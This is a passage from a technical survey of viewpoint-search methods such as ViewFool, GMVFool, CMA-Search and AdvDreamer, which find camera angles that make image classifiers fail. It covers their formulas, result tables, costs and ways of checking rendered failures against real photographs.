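2. Draw 50 random vectors $\varepsilon$ with six numbers each, and convert them into viewpoints with $u = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ and $v = a\tanh(u) + b$.
3. Render a 400 × 400 picture from each viewpoint, resize it for the classifier, and record the loss for the right label.
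4. Average the two gradient formulas over the 50 pictures, with $\lambda = 0.01$.
5. Update $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 100 rounds.
7. Record the centre, $a\tanh(\mu) + b$, and draw 100 new viewpoints from the final distribution to measure the attack success rate.

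The code released by Dong and colleagues draws 51 views per round by default and prints the average loss and entropy as it runs. One search of 5,000 renders took about 4.5 hours on an RTX 3090, or 3.2 seconds per render. At that rate, searching 100 objects takes almost 19 days per classifier, plus the time to build the copies.

The experiments took about 500 GPU-days in total, so Dong and colleagues ran each one only once and give no error bars. They also recommend testing other classifiers on a fixed set of renders instead of repeating the search for each. Renderers as fast as Instant-NGP have made this advice out of date.

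Dong and colleagues call the centre from step 7 the optimal adversarial viewpoint, and they measured the failure rates given earlier for the single worst view of each object at this point. The search may have rendered a worse view. Keeping the highest-loss picture out of all 5,000 takes no extra rendering and gives the tester a second candidate, although a picture that stands out from its neighbours may well show a rendering defect.

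### Results on rendered images

The main experiment used 100 textured 3D models from BlenderKit, an online library. Dong and colleagues chose rigid objects, which ruled out animals, that were common, easy for people to recognise, and in one of ImageNet's categories. The objects cover 85 of those categories. They did not use the research collection ShapeNet because its textures were not realistic enough. For each object, they searched against ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 separately in three ways, varying only the shifts, only the rotations, or all six numbers.

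| Free numbers | $\lambda$ | ResNet-50, sampled views | ResNet-50, centre | ViT-B/16, sampled views | ViT-B/16, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 0 | 54.27% | 60% | 46.30% | 55% |
| Shifts | 0.01 | 55.24% | 67% | 43.10% | 59% |
| Rotations | 0 | 89.62% | 94% | 83.07% | 87% |
| Rotations | 0.01 | 84.25% | 96% | 79.25% | 91% |
| All six | 0 | 92.01% | 96% | 85.02% | 91% |
| All six | 0.01 | 88.79% | 98% | 82.14% | 92% |

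With all six numbers free and $\lambda = 0.01$, ResNet-50 misclassified 88.79% of the views drawn from the final distributions, compared with 53.98% of random views. For ViT-B/16, the rates were 82.14% and 47.52%. At the centres of the final distributions, ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of views and ViT-B/16 misclassified 92%. The classifiers made many of these errors with high confidence. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a render of a green apple "tennis ball" with 97.81% confidence and one of a traffic light "mortarboard" with 91.97%.

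The centre figures come from one view of each of 100 objects. The 95% confidence interval is about 93% to 99.8% for 98 failures out of 100, and about 85% to 96% for 92. These intervals overlap, so the centre results alone are weak evidence that ViT-B/16 is the more robust network. But it had lower failure rates in every row of the table, and also on random views.

Rotations account for most of the search's success. Searching over shifts as well as rotations raised ResNet-50's failure rate among sampled views by less than 5 percentage points. The search over shifts alone used a single fixed camera direction, which limits what it shows about shifts in general.

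The benefit of searching is clearest for a stronger classifier. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* reports a later run of ViewFool against four networks. Swin-B, a transformer, misclassified only 19.88% of random views but 73.85% of views from the distributions that ViewFool found. ResNet-50 misclassified 64.12% and 91.50%, respectively. For most objects, the search found regions of viewpoints that Swin-B handles poorly, whereas random testing alone would have suggested that it handles unusual angles fairly well.

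The 88.79% failure rate for ResNet-50 seems to depend partly on which trained version of the network one tests. The 10,000 pictures in ImageNet-V come from the distributions found with the same settings, so ResNet-50 should fail on them at about the same rate. Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 12.5% on these pictures, a failure rate of 87.5%. But the table that accompanies Dong and colleagues' code gives an accuracy of 23.56%, a failure rate of about 76%. The most likely explanation is that the second measurement used a ResNet-50 with the same design but different training. If so, some failures are specific to one set of learned weights, and a tester should search against the exact version that will be in use.

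### What changing λ does

Dong and colleagues repeated the search on ResNet-50 with six values of $\lambda$. The last six columns give the standard deviation of each viewpoint number in the final distributions.

| $\lambda$ | Sampled views | Centre | Yaw | Pitch | Roll | $\Delta x$ | $\Delta y$ | $\Delta z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.01% | 96% | 4.6° | 1.7° | 2.5° | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.029 |
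| 0.0001 | 90.69% | 97% | 6.8° | 2.1° | 3.4° | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.037 |
| 0.001 | 90.63% | 98% | 15.7° | 3.4° | 6.6° | 0.062 | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 88.79% | 98% | 21.6° | 3.4° | 7.5° | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 88.85% | 98% | 22.2° | 3.6° | 8.0° | 0.066 | 0.113 | 0.063 |
| 1.0 | 77.00% | 92% | 23.9° | 4.2° | 9.2° | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0.069 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01 increased the yaw spread from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees and lowered the failure rate among sampled views by only about 3 points. This is the strongest result in favour of the entropy term. Even with $\lambda = 0$, the distribution did not shrink to a single point, presumably because the search stopped after 100 rounds.

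Over the same interval, success at the centre rose from 96% to 98%. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the entropy term helps the search reach better peaks. A difference of two objects out of 100 in a single run is very little evidence by itself. But the centre did better with $\lambda = 0.01$ in all six such comparisons in the earlier results table, three for each network. That makes chance a less likely explanation, although every comparison used the same 100 objects.

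Dong and colleagues also tested whether views found against one network cause other networks to fail. They ran nine other classifiers on views from the ResNet-50 search, and all nine failed more often on the views found with $\lambda = 0.01$ than on those found with $\lambda = 0$, by 1.4 to 6.1 points. For the ViT-B/16 search, six of the nine failed more often and three failed less often. So the entropy term probably helps failures transfer to other classifiers, but not reliably.

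The spreads in the table are not a reliable measure of the size of the failing regions. At $\lambda = 1$ the standard deviation is between 6.6% and 7.1% of the permitted range on all six axes. The testers chose those ranges, and there is no obvious reason for a failing region to fill the same share of the range in yaw as in distance. The starting spread, the step size and the number of rounds are more plausible causes of the similarity. Adam would contribute to it, since it makes parameters with large and small gradients move at about the same speed. A tester can measure a failing region by stepping outwards from the centre until the classifier is right again.

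### The test with simulated camera error

Someone photographing the real object will miss the intended viewpoint slightly. To simulate this error on the renders, Dong and colleagues drew 20 random viewpoints from a box around the centre of each distribution and measured how often ResNet-50 failed. The box extended in both directions by between 1% and 10% of the full range of each viewpoint parameter. At 1%, the camera could be off by up to 3.6 degrees in yaw, 0.6 in pitch and 1.4 in roll; at 10%, by up to 36, 6 and 14 degrees. The centres found with $\lambda = 0.01$ were more robust to these errors than those found with $\lambda = 0$.

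The result makes sense, because a wide distribution can only have a high average loss if the views around its centre fail too. A careful photographer can keep errors well below 36 degrees, so the small errors are the relevant ones for them. The simulation also treats the six errors as independent, while a person who steps to one side usually turns the camera to keep the object in the frame. Every picture came from the digital copy, so the test covers mistakes in placing the camera but not the other differences between a render and a photograph.

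### Recognising a search that has gone wrong

A ViewFool run always returns a distribution, even if the search failed. The tester should therefore save the average loss, the entropy, and all twelve values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ after each round. If the loss ends where it began, the steps were too small, the gradient was too noisy, or the classifier handles that part of the range well. Using more views per round would reduce the noise in the gradient.

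When the spread collapses, the entropy keeps falling. Halving the spread on one axis lowers the entropy by about 0.7. The absolute value means little because it depends on the units, and it can be negative. If the final yaw spread is a degree or less, the search may have found an isolated error or a defect in the copy. Rendering a small grid of views within 5 degrees of the centre will show whether neighbouring views fail too. If they don't, the tester can search again with a larger $\lambda$. The released code has separate settings for the centre and the spread, so the tester can widen the distribution without pulling it towards the middle of the range.

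A distribution near a bound can look collapsed in degrees even though its spread in $u$ is still large. For example, if the roll has $\mu = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, one standard deviation either side of the centre covers only the angles from 159.1 to 159.9 degrees. The tester should compare $\sigma$ with the spread in degrees, and treat any $\mu$ above about 2 or below about −2 as a warning. Such a value usually means that the loss was still rising at the bound and that worse views lie outside it.

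A worst view at the edge of the search range is legitimate if the camera physically can't go further. If the bound was a guess, the tester should reconsider it and check whether the photographs covered that edge, because copies are often poor there. For yaw, the edge at 180 degrees is only where the two ends of the range meet, so the tester should search again with a range from 0 to 360.

Different starting points can lead to different answers because the method climbs towards a nearby peak. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) shows this on the Rastrigin function, a standard test problem with many regularly spaced dips. Natural evolution strategies settled in one of the shallower dips, much as ordinary gradient descent does, while a method that keeps a scattered group of candidates found the deepest. Viewpoint searches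 face the same difficulty, since a map of ResNet-50's loss over yaw and pitch in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* has several separate peaks for one object.

When searches from different starts disagree, the tester can first repeat each search from the same start with new random draws. If the repeats differ, noise is at least part of the cause. If each start consistently leads to a different answer, the tester should compare the losses. Centres that lie far apart and have similarly high losses are probably separate failing regions, and the tester should report them all. A centre with a much lower loss is more likely a minor peak where the search got stuck.

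When rendering is slow, the tester must decide how to divide the renders between starts. An earlier version of *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) gives a fixed share of the budget to the first run, the same share of what is left to the second, and so on. With the paper's share of one fifth, a budget of 25,000 renders gives 5,000 to the first run, 4,000 to the second and 3,200 to the third. On a test function with many peaks, a single long run was faster when it succeeded but often got stuck, while repeated restarts were slower but reliably found the best peak. At 60 renders per second, ten full searches of 5,000 views take about 14 minutes of rendering per object, so a tester with a fast copy can run all ten.

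## Finding several failure regions, faster and from less data

Restarting ViewFool from different points can reveal several failing regions, but each run returns only one. Its single bell curve also can't follow a slanted region, in which the failing yaw angles shift as the camera rises. The search also needs a copy built from about 100 photographs. Later methods each remove one of these limits. GMVFool fits several bell curves in one search, CMA-Search learns how the axes vary together, and AdvDreamer works from a single photograph.

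### Several bell curves in one search

Suppose a classifier fails on a chair whenever the yaw is within 10 degrees of −60 or 60 degrees. A bell curve centred between the two bands, with a standard deviation of 60 degrees, puts 16% of its views in them. Two curves, one centred on each band and each with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, put 79% there. ViewFool would probably settle on one band and miss the other. Dong and colleagues recognised this and suggested restarts or a mixture of distributions.

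Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, fit such a mixture with a method called GMVFool. It combines $K$ bell curves, or components:

$$p(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k\, \mathcal{N}(u;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k = 1$$

Each component has its own centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ on each of the six axes, and its weight $\omega_k$ is the share of views that come from it. Five components have 65 parameters in total, compared with ViewFool's twelve. To draw a view, the program picks a component at random according to the weights, draws $u$ from that component's bell curve, and squeezes $u$ into the permitted range with $\tanh$ as before.

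The updates come from the same natural-gradient calculation as ViewFool's. With $\mathbb{E}_k$ for the average over views drawn from component $k$, they simplify to

$$\nabla_{\omega_k} = \mathbb{E}_k[L] - \lambda\omega_k, \qquad \nabla_{\mu_k} = \mathbb{E}_k\big[L\,\sigma_k\varepsilon\big] - 2\lambda\omega_k\,\mathbb{E}_k\big[\tanh(u)\big]$$

$$\nabla_{\sigma_k} = \mathbb{E}_k\Big[L\,\frac{\sigma_k(\varepsilon^2-1)}{2}\Big] + \lambda\omega_k\,\mathbb{E}_k\Big[\frac{1 - 2\sigma_k\varepsilon\tanh(u)}{\sigma_k}\Big]$$

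Each component therefore moves and widens as it would in a separate ViewFool search, except that the factor $\omega_k$ reduces the effect of the entropy term. The weights shift towards components with a high average loss. Suppose two components each have a weight of 0.5, and their average losses are 4 and 2. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the tiny $\lambda$ term, the weights become 0.9 and 0.7. The program then rescales them to 0.56 and 0.44 so that they add up to 1.

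These formulas don't push the components apart, so two of them can converge on the same peak. Ruan and colleagues report that surplus components overlap or fade when an object has few failing regions. $K$ is therefore an upper limit on the number of regions found, and the tester has to count them afterwards. One way is to measure each component's failure rate separately, then render views along the line between each pair of centres. If the classifier gets some of those views right, the two regions are probably separate, although a single curved region could also produce that result.

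The table gives the failure rate among sampled views and the entropy of the final distribution for two of the four networks compared.

| Search | ResNet-50, failures | ResNet-50, entropy | Swin-B, failures | Swin-B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViewFool | 91.50% | −10.14 | 73.85% | −10.71 |
| GMVFool, $K=1$ | 92.13% | −10.17 | 74.02% | −10.62 |
| GMVFool, $K=3$ | 89.20% | −3.75 | 72.48% | −4.05 |
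| GMVFool, $K=5$ | 91.56% | −0.69 | 70.16% | −1.07 |

With one component, GMVFool is essentially ViewFool, and the two give similar results. With five components, the entropy on ResNet-50 rises from about −10.1 to −0.7, while the failure rate stays near 91.5%. On the stronger Swin-B, the wider search lowers the failure rate by almost 4 percentage points.

Mixing alone cannot explain the whole rise in entropy. Five completely separate bell curves with equal weights have an entropy only $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, higher than one such curve. To account for the other 7.9, the components would have to be, on average, about 3.7 times as wide on every axis as ViewFool's single curve. That is surprising, because the entropy term pushes each component to widen less. Either the components became much wider for some other reason, or the entropy figures for different values of $K$ are not comparable. Plots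 of the fitted distributions are better evidence that GMVFool finds several regions, since the curves for $K=5$ have more peaks than ViewFool's.

The best $K$ depends on the purpose. Ruan and colleagues recommend few components for finding the worst views but used 15 to generate varied views for training classifiers.

### Where the 160-fold speed-up comes from

Ruan and colleagues report that ViewFool took 8 hours per object on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card and GMVFool took 3 minutes, which makes GMVFool 160 times as fast. But they also replaced the original NeRF with Instant-NGP, so the two methods differ in their renderer as well as their search method.

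The published settings help separate the two effects. ViewFool runs 100 rounds of 50 views, and GMVFool runs 50 rounds of 100 views, so both render 5,000 views. If the timed searches used these settings, ViewFool took 5.8 seconds per view and GMVFool took 0.036 seconds. Using several bell curves doesn't make each view faster to render, so nearly all of the speed-up must come from Instant-NGP and other improvements to the code. GMVFool's time per view is also plausible for Instant-NGP, since Müller and colleagues report rendering times of tens of milliseconds for a much larger picture.

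*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, the shorter conference version of the work, mentions that the team also ran ViewFool with Instant-NGP in its training experiments. It gives no search time for that combination, but the search should take about 3 minutes by the same arithmetic.

The mixture does save time in another way, because a single search can cover several regions, but it divides the renders between them. Five components with equal weights get about 1,000 views each, or 20 per round, which makes their updates noisier than those of a search with 50 views per round. Five separate ViewFool searches would give each region 5,000 views and take about 15 minutes with the fast renderer. That is a short time to spend on one important object, but the mixture is much more attractive for thousands of objects or for training that repeats the search many times.

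### Following a slanted region

CMA-Search uses CMA-ES, the search method mentioned earlier that learns correlations between the axes. It describes its bell curve with a covariance matrix, which records the spread on each axis and how strongly each pair of axes varies together. In each round, it draws a batch of views, ranks them, and uses only the best ones to update the centre and the matrix $C$:

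$$C_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta_1-\eta_m)\,C + \eta_1\, p\,p^{\top} + \frac{\eta_m}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i\, d_i^{\top}$$

Here $d_i$ is the step from the old centre to the $i$-th of the $m$ best views, and $p$ is a running average of the centre's recent moves. The learning rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_m$ control how fast the matrix changes. The full method also adjusts an overall step size, which the formula leaves out.

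A search over yaw and roll shows the effect. It starts with a standard deviation of 5 degrees on both axes and no correlation, so its draws form a round cloud. Suppose the three best views lie (6, 4), (3, 5) and (9, 6) degrees from the centre, with yaw first. The centre moves to their average, (6, 5). The average squared step is 42 in yaw and 25.7 in roll, and the average product of the two is 31. With $\eta_1 = 0$ and $\eta_m = 0.3$, the new matrix is

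$$0.7\begin{bmatrix} 25 & 0 \\ 0 & 25 \end{bmatrix} + 0.3\begin{bmatrix} 42 & 31 \\ 31 & 25.7 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 30.1 & 9.3 \\ 9.3 & 25.2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The cloud is now an ellipse, with a standard deviation of 6.1 degrees along a diagonal and 4.2 degrees across it. The next batch will contain more views in which yaw and roll increase together, the direction that worked. The method measures the steps from the old centre because the three best views lie within about 3 degrees of the new one, and measuring from there would shrink the cloud while the search was still making progress.

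CMA-ES still fits only one bell curve, so finding several regions still takes restarts or a mixture.

### Failures close to correct views

Madan and colleagues used CMA-Search to find out how far a camera has to move from a correctly classified view before the classifier fails. The search starts at such a view, samples camera settings near it, and favours those that lower the classifier's confidence in the right label. It stops at the first error or after 15 rounds, so it returns at most one failing view and doesn't measure the size of the failure region around it.

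Madan and colleagues trained the classifiers on about half a million renders, with 1,000 views of each 3D model and camera positions spread evenly in all directions. They gave every object the same plain material, so the networks had to rely on shape. The search varied ten camera parameters, including field of view, and kept them within the range used for training.

For a ResNet-18, the method found a nearby error from 71% of the starting views. The rate was 58% for a pretrained ResNet-18, 45% for a network designed to tolerate small image shifts, and 85% to 86% for three transformers. The transformers were also less accurate on new views of familiar objects, at 58% to 64%, so they had more errors near their correct views. Each rate comes from 20 starting views and ten repetitions, so differences of a few points mean little.

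An average change of only 1.83% in the camera position was enough to find an error. The small distance matters more than finding an error at all, because ResNet-18 was wrong on about a quarter of all views, and ten random views from the whole range would include at least one error 94% of the time. The errors also showed no clear pattern over the range of camera positions, which suggests many small failing areas between correct views. A few wide bell curves would describe such areas poorly.

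Madan and colleagues also tried gradient descent through a differentiable renderer and found that it worked poorly with so few parameters. Gaussian splatting makes camera gradients quick to compute, but this result suggests that a tester should still compare a gradient search with one that only ranks views.

In a further experiment, they replaced the 3D models with ImageNet photographs. A network generated slightly shifted views from each photograph, and CMA-Search found shifts that misled a ResNet-18 and CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to text. The network could move the camera but not turn it, and the team left out the blurred pictures it sometimes produced. They reported examples but no success rate.

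### Searching from one photograph

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) goes further by rotating the object itself, using only one photograph of it. The method, AdvDreamer, keeps the camera still and varies six numbers: three rotations of the object, two shifts within the picture and a change of size.

1. A segmentation program cuts the object out of the photograph. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, fills the hole in the background.
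2. TripoSR, a network that estimates a 3D shape from a single picture, reconstructs the object.
3. The search draws a batch of rotations, shifts and sizes, and the program renders the object with each.
4. A second diffusion model puts each render back into the background and adds shadows and overlaps with other objects.
5. Two scores rate each finished picture, one for how badly it matches the right label and one for how natural it looks.
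6. CMA-ES updates its bell curve from the ten most misleading pictures, or rather from the five of those that look most natural. Steps 3 to 6 run for 15 rounds.

The label score works for any model that can compare images with text. The model turns the picture and the phrase "a photo of a chair" into lists of numbers, and the similarity $s_i$ measures how closely the picture's list matches the list for label $i$. The loss is

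$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where $t$ is the right label. The similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the loss changes little. With 1,000 labels, if the similarity is 0.3 for the right one and 0.2 for all others, the loss is 6.81. It rises only to 6.91 if the right label's similarity also falls to 0.2. This doesn't matter for CMA-ES, which needs only the ranking.

The choice of loss made a modest difference in the ablations, which are tests that change one part of a method at a time. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, classified 54.0% of sampled pictures correctly with this loss and between 54.9% and 58.1% with three alternatives. At the centre of the distribution, one alternative lowered accuracy slightly more, to 17.1% compared with 17.4% for this loss.

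### The naturalness score

Without the naturalness score, the search often drifted towards images of distorted or floating objects, because these also mislead classifiers. Ruan and colleagues trained a small network to recognise such images. They generated 120,000 examples, had GPT-4o rate each for realism and physical plausibility on a five-point scale, and asked volunteers to correct the ratings.

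Adding the score raised the average realism of the pictures from 1.60 to 2.52 and their plausibility from 1.39 to 2.57, on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenCLIP's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 54.0%, so some of the failures without the score probably came from bad pictures. However, the network had been trained mostly on GPT-4o's judgements, and GPT-4o also provided the final ratings, so somewhat higher ratings were to be expected.

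The network's agreement with human ratings is less impressive. The supplement to *Advdreamer Unveils* reports that the network came within one point of the human rating on 67.8% of 175 test pictures, and GPT-4o on 64.9%, a difference of about five pictures. Two people picking ratings at random would come within one point of each other 52% of the time. Filtering by the score can remove some obviously broken pictures, but a person still has to inspect the ones the search returns.

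### Results and cost

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on 300 photographs from 30 ImageNet categories. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 98.0% on the original photographs and 62.6% after random changes to the object. Accuracy was 54.0% on pictures drawn from the distribution the search found, and 18.0% at the centre of that distribution.

Random changes alone account for 35 of the 44 points between the original photographs and the sampled pictures. Some of this loss may come from the processing, since cutting out, reconstructing and recomposing an object can damage its image even at the original angle. A better baseline would put each photograph through all these steps without moving the object. The gap between the centre and the views around it may mean that the centre lies in a narrow failing region, but it may also mean that the picture generated there has a defect.

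One search takes about 16.5 minutes on an RTX 3090. The slowest step takes about 6 seconds per picture, and the published times fit roughly ten pictures per round, or 150 per search, far fewer than GMVFool's 5,000. With only ten pictures in a round, step 6 keeps them all as "most misleading" and selects only for naturalness, so a tester who rebuilds the method should draw more. The published rotation range is narrower than ViewFool's. Yaw covers a full circle, but pitch varies by only 20 degrees in each direction and roll by only 10.

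### Reproducing the pictures with real objects

Ruan and colleagues checked the results on 12 real objects, including a forklift, a shoe and a street sign. They photographed each object, ran the search against OpenCLIP, arranged the object and camera to match the picture the search found, and filmed it. OpenCLIP had classified all the ordinary photographs correctly and all the generated pictures incorrectly. Its average accuracy on the 3,807 video frames was 51.3%.

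| Object | OpenCLIP's accuracy on real frames | Object | OpenCLIP's accuracy on real frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water jug | 0.0% | Airliner | 49.4% |
| Rubbish bin | 0.4% | Ambulance | 68.4% |
| Fire engine | 1.0% | Forklift | 85.0% |
| Police van | 25.3% | Tank | 90.9% |
| Traffic light | 47.2% | Laptop | 99.5% |
| Street sign | 48.2% | Shoe | 100.0% |

Results varied widely around the average. The failures of the jug, the bin and the fire engine persisted almost completely in the real frames, while those of the laptop and the shoe nearly disappeared. The large number of frames adds little certainty, because frames from the same video are nearly identical and there were only 12 objects. The failures also carried over to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. When it had to choose the object's name from a list, its accuracy was 83.3% on the ordinary photographs, 25.0%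 on the generated pictures and 33.6% on the real frames.

### The invented side of the object

Like any method that copies an object from one photograph, TripoSR has to infer what the back looks like, and the classifier may fail because the inferred back is wrong.

Ruan and colleagues repeat Dong and colleagues' argument that such errors are unlikely to mislead a model over a whole distribution of views. The argument is reasonable for flaws that vary from picture to picture, such as those the second diffusion model introduces. It is weaker for the invented back, which stays the same in every picture from one search. A misleading back can therefore cause errors over a wide range of angles, and these errors can look exactly like a genuine failure region.

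Another comparison in the supplement strengthens the objection. GPT-4o misclassified 38.4% of AdvDreamer's pictures, but only 4.5% of ViewFool's, 7.6% of GMVFool's, and at most 2% of real photographs of objects in unusual poses from two public collections. The photographs should be easier because they were not found by a search. Still, GPT-4o handled real objects at odd angles well, so some of its errors on the generated pictures may come from how they were made. In the same table, AdvDreamer's pictures score higher for realism than ViewFool's, which have plain backgrounds, but lower than the photographs.

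A tester can reduce the problem by limiting the rotation to views of the side the photograph shows, or by taking a second photograph from behind and using a reconstruction method that accepts both. If the object is available, the best check is to photograph it from the failing angle.

### Newer renderers

None of these searches depends on a particular renderer, so a tester can run GMVFool or CMA-ES unchanged on a Gaussian-splatting copy. But recent work has mostly used splatting and generated views for other purposes. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides misleading colours in a splatting scene so that they appear only from chosen viewpoints. It changes the object instead of searching for a camera position. *InfiNoVA* (2026) adds new views to the recorded demonstrations from which robots learn.

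Work on robots comes closest to a viewpoint search. *Eva-VLA* (2025) fits distributions over physical changes that make robot-control models fail, much as ViewFool does for classifiers. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites evaluations in which changes to the camera lowered robots' success rates from over 90% to below 30%, which shows why such tests are needed. These rates are not comparable with the share of misclassified views, because a robot's failure involves a whole sequence of actions.

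### Choosing a method

A tester who can photograph the object from all sides should build a fast copy and begin by testing a few thousand random views. If the classifier fails on many of them, grouping the failures by viewpoint may reveal the main regions. A separate CMA-ES search can then start from each group and look for the worst views in that region. Each search takes a few minutes, so this approach is a good default for a single object.

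GMVFool makes more sense for a large collection of objects, with about five components per object. Results for one object can also speed up the search on others of the same kind. Ruan, Dong and colleagues mapped ResNet-50's loss for several sofas and found similar failure regions, so the result for one sofa is a good starting point for the next.

If random views rarely fail, CMA-Search can test how stable the classifier's correct answers are. The tester starts the search from the views the camera will see most often and records the distance to the nearest error it finds. If the search finds no error, the tester should repeat it with new random draws and more rounds than the published limit of 15, which leaves little time to learn the shape of a region with ten parameters.

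AdvDreamer is useful when the tester has only one photograph of an object, such as a vehicle they can't visit. It can suggest which angles to photograph later, but half of the real frames in its own test were classified correctly, so its failure rate is not a reliable estimate of the real object's failure rate.

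## Checking that a failure found in renders is real

The searches described so far return renders that the classifier labels wrongly, and a wrong label can have three causes. In a rendering error, the render doesn't match how the real object looks. In an unlabellable view, the render is accurate but shows too little of the object for anyone to name it. In a classifier error, the render is accurate and people recognise the object, but the classifier doesn't. Only classifier errors are viewpoint failures, so the tester has to sort the results before reporting a failure rate.

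### A procedure for sorting failures

These steps run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Render a few more views within 5 degrees of the failing one and look at them all. A floating fragment, a smear or a missing part points to a rendering error.
2. Render the same viewpoint from a second reconstruction. If the classifier now gives the right label, a flaw in the first copy probably misled it.
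3. Show the remaining renders to people who have never seen the object, and mark the ones they can't name.
4. Photograph the real object from the failing viewpoints, and show the photographs to the classifier and to a new group of people.

| Classifier's label for the photograph | People's answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Most name the object | Classifier error |
| Wrong | Most can't name it | Unlabellable view |
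| Right | Any | Rendering error, or the photographer missed the viewpoint |

To distinguish between the two explanations in the last row, the tester can add the new photograph to the original set, use COLMAP to estimate where the camera was, and render the copy from that position. If the classifier gets this render wrong but the photograph right, the difference between the two pictures caused the error. If it gets both right, the photographer missed the failing region and should try again.

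A second reconstruction is useful only if it doesn't repeat the flaws of the first. Two reconstructions built from the same photographs share any errors in the camera positions, and neither shows an underside that nobody photographed, so it is better to build the second from new photographs. If COLMAP processes both sets of photographs together, the reconstructions share one coordinate system, and the same six numbers describe the same view in each.

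A large test can produce thousands of failures, too many to photograph. The tester can photograph a random sample instead. If 17 of 20 sampled failures persist in the photographs, the estimated share of real ones is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 97%.

### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a render and a photograph taken from the same viewpoint. It arises because the copy may have slightly wrong shapes or colours, and because it leaves out things such as the lighting on the day, the background, and the camera's blur and exposure. A person may hardly notice these differences, but a classifier may react to them. Searching makes the problem worse because it selects the renders with the highest loss. If a flaw in the copy raises the loss, the search moves towards views that show it.

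Testing the classifier on ordinary views before searching for failures is a quick way to check the renders. Ollikka and colleagues rendered their objects within 10 degrees of upright, and the five vision-only networks were right on 91.1% to 100% of these pictures, so the artificial look of the renders can't explain the much lower scores on rotated objects. Results varied more in Leclerc and colleagues' tests, where ResNet-18 recognised a rendered lemon in simple poses on a white background 100% of the time but a rendered bowl only 17.5% of the time. On ImageNet photographs, it recognised lemons 76% of the time and bowls 84% of the time. The bowl may have been badly rendered or unusual in shape or appearance. Either way, its failures from odd angles would be weak evidence that viewpoint was the cause.

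Dong and colleagues measured the part of the reality gap that comes from the copy. They had built copies of 100 bought 3D models, so they could render the worst view of each object again from the original model. *ViewFool* labels these second renders "real", but they are not photographs. The table shows the share of objects that the classifier got wrong at the worst view, for searches with the entropy term.

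| Free numbers | ResNet-50, copy | ResNet-50, source model | ViT-B/16, copy | ViT-B/16, source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 67% | 46% | 59% | 32% |
| Rotations | 96% | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| All six | 98% | 91% | 92% | 88% |

With all six numbers free, ResNet-50 failed on 98 of the 100 copies and 91 of the source models. At most two of those 91 failures could involve the two objects it had not failed on as copies, so 7 to 9 of the 98 failures disappeared when the source model replaced the copy. Reconstruction flaws therefore explain only a small share of ResNet-50's failures.

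The searches over shifts alone were much less reliable. At least 21 of ResNet-50's 67 failures disappeared, as did at least 27 of ViT-B/16's 59. One likely reason is that real failures are rarer when the camera keeps an ordinary angle, so flaws in the copy cause a larger share of the failures found. Suppose flaws cause a false failure for 5 objects in 100. If 90 other objects have real failures, about 5% of the findings are false, but if only 10 do, a third are false. Stronger classifiers also have fewer real failures, so testers have to check the failures reported for them more carefully.

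The entropy term narrowed the gap between the copy and the source model when all six numbers could vary, from 9 to 7 percentage points for ResNet-50 and from 14 to 4 for ViT-B/16. When only the shifts could vary, it widened the gap for both networks.

The labels also show how closely the copies match their source models. *ViewFool* presents seven objects in both versions, and ResNet-50 gave five of them the same wrong label in both. For four of those five, it was less confident on the source model. Its confidence that a green apple was a tennis ball, for example, fell from 97.81% to 73.09%. The labels for the other two objects changed. A forklift went from "rocking chair" on the copy to "folding chair" on the source model, and a street sign went from "spatula" to the correct label, though with only 11.74% confidence. Small flaws in the copies apparently inflated the classifier's confidence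 in many real errors.

### Views from below the object

About half of ViewFool's roll range seems to lie below the object, where the copies had no training pictures. The search that varied only the shifts supports this, because it kept the roll at 65 degrees, which would be a natural view from 25 degrees above. The full search very probably used the lower half, since some of the worst views show objects that look upside down, and the permitted tilt of 30 degrees is too small to cause that.

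However, the source models have their own undersides, and ResNet-50 still failed on 91 of the 100, so badly reconstructed undersides can't explain most of the failures. The comparison is limited because it covers only one view per object, while all 10,000 pictures in ImageNet-V come from the copies. An artist may also have left a source model's underside blank because buyers rarely look at it.

The tester can calculate the angle between each failing view and the nearest training camera, and report failures with angles above, say, 20 degrees separately.

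### Photographs of real objects

Dong and colleagues also tested eight real objects. They searched each object's rendered copy for views that misled ResNet-50, then filmed the real object with a phone from around the worst viewpoint and took 100 frames from each video.

| Object | Frames misclassified | Object | Frames misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warplane 1 | 100% | Keyboard | 100% |
| Warplane 2 | 81% | Shoe | 100% |
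| Pineapple | 95% | Orange | 0% |
| School bus | 100% | French loaf | 99% |

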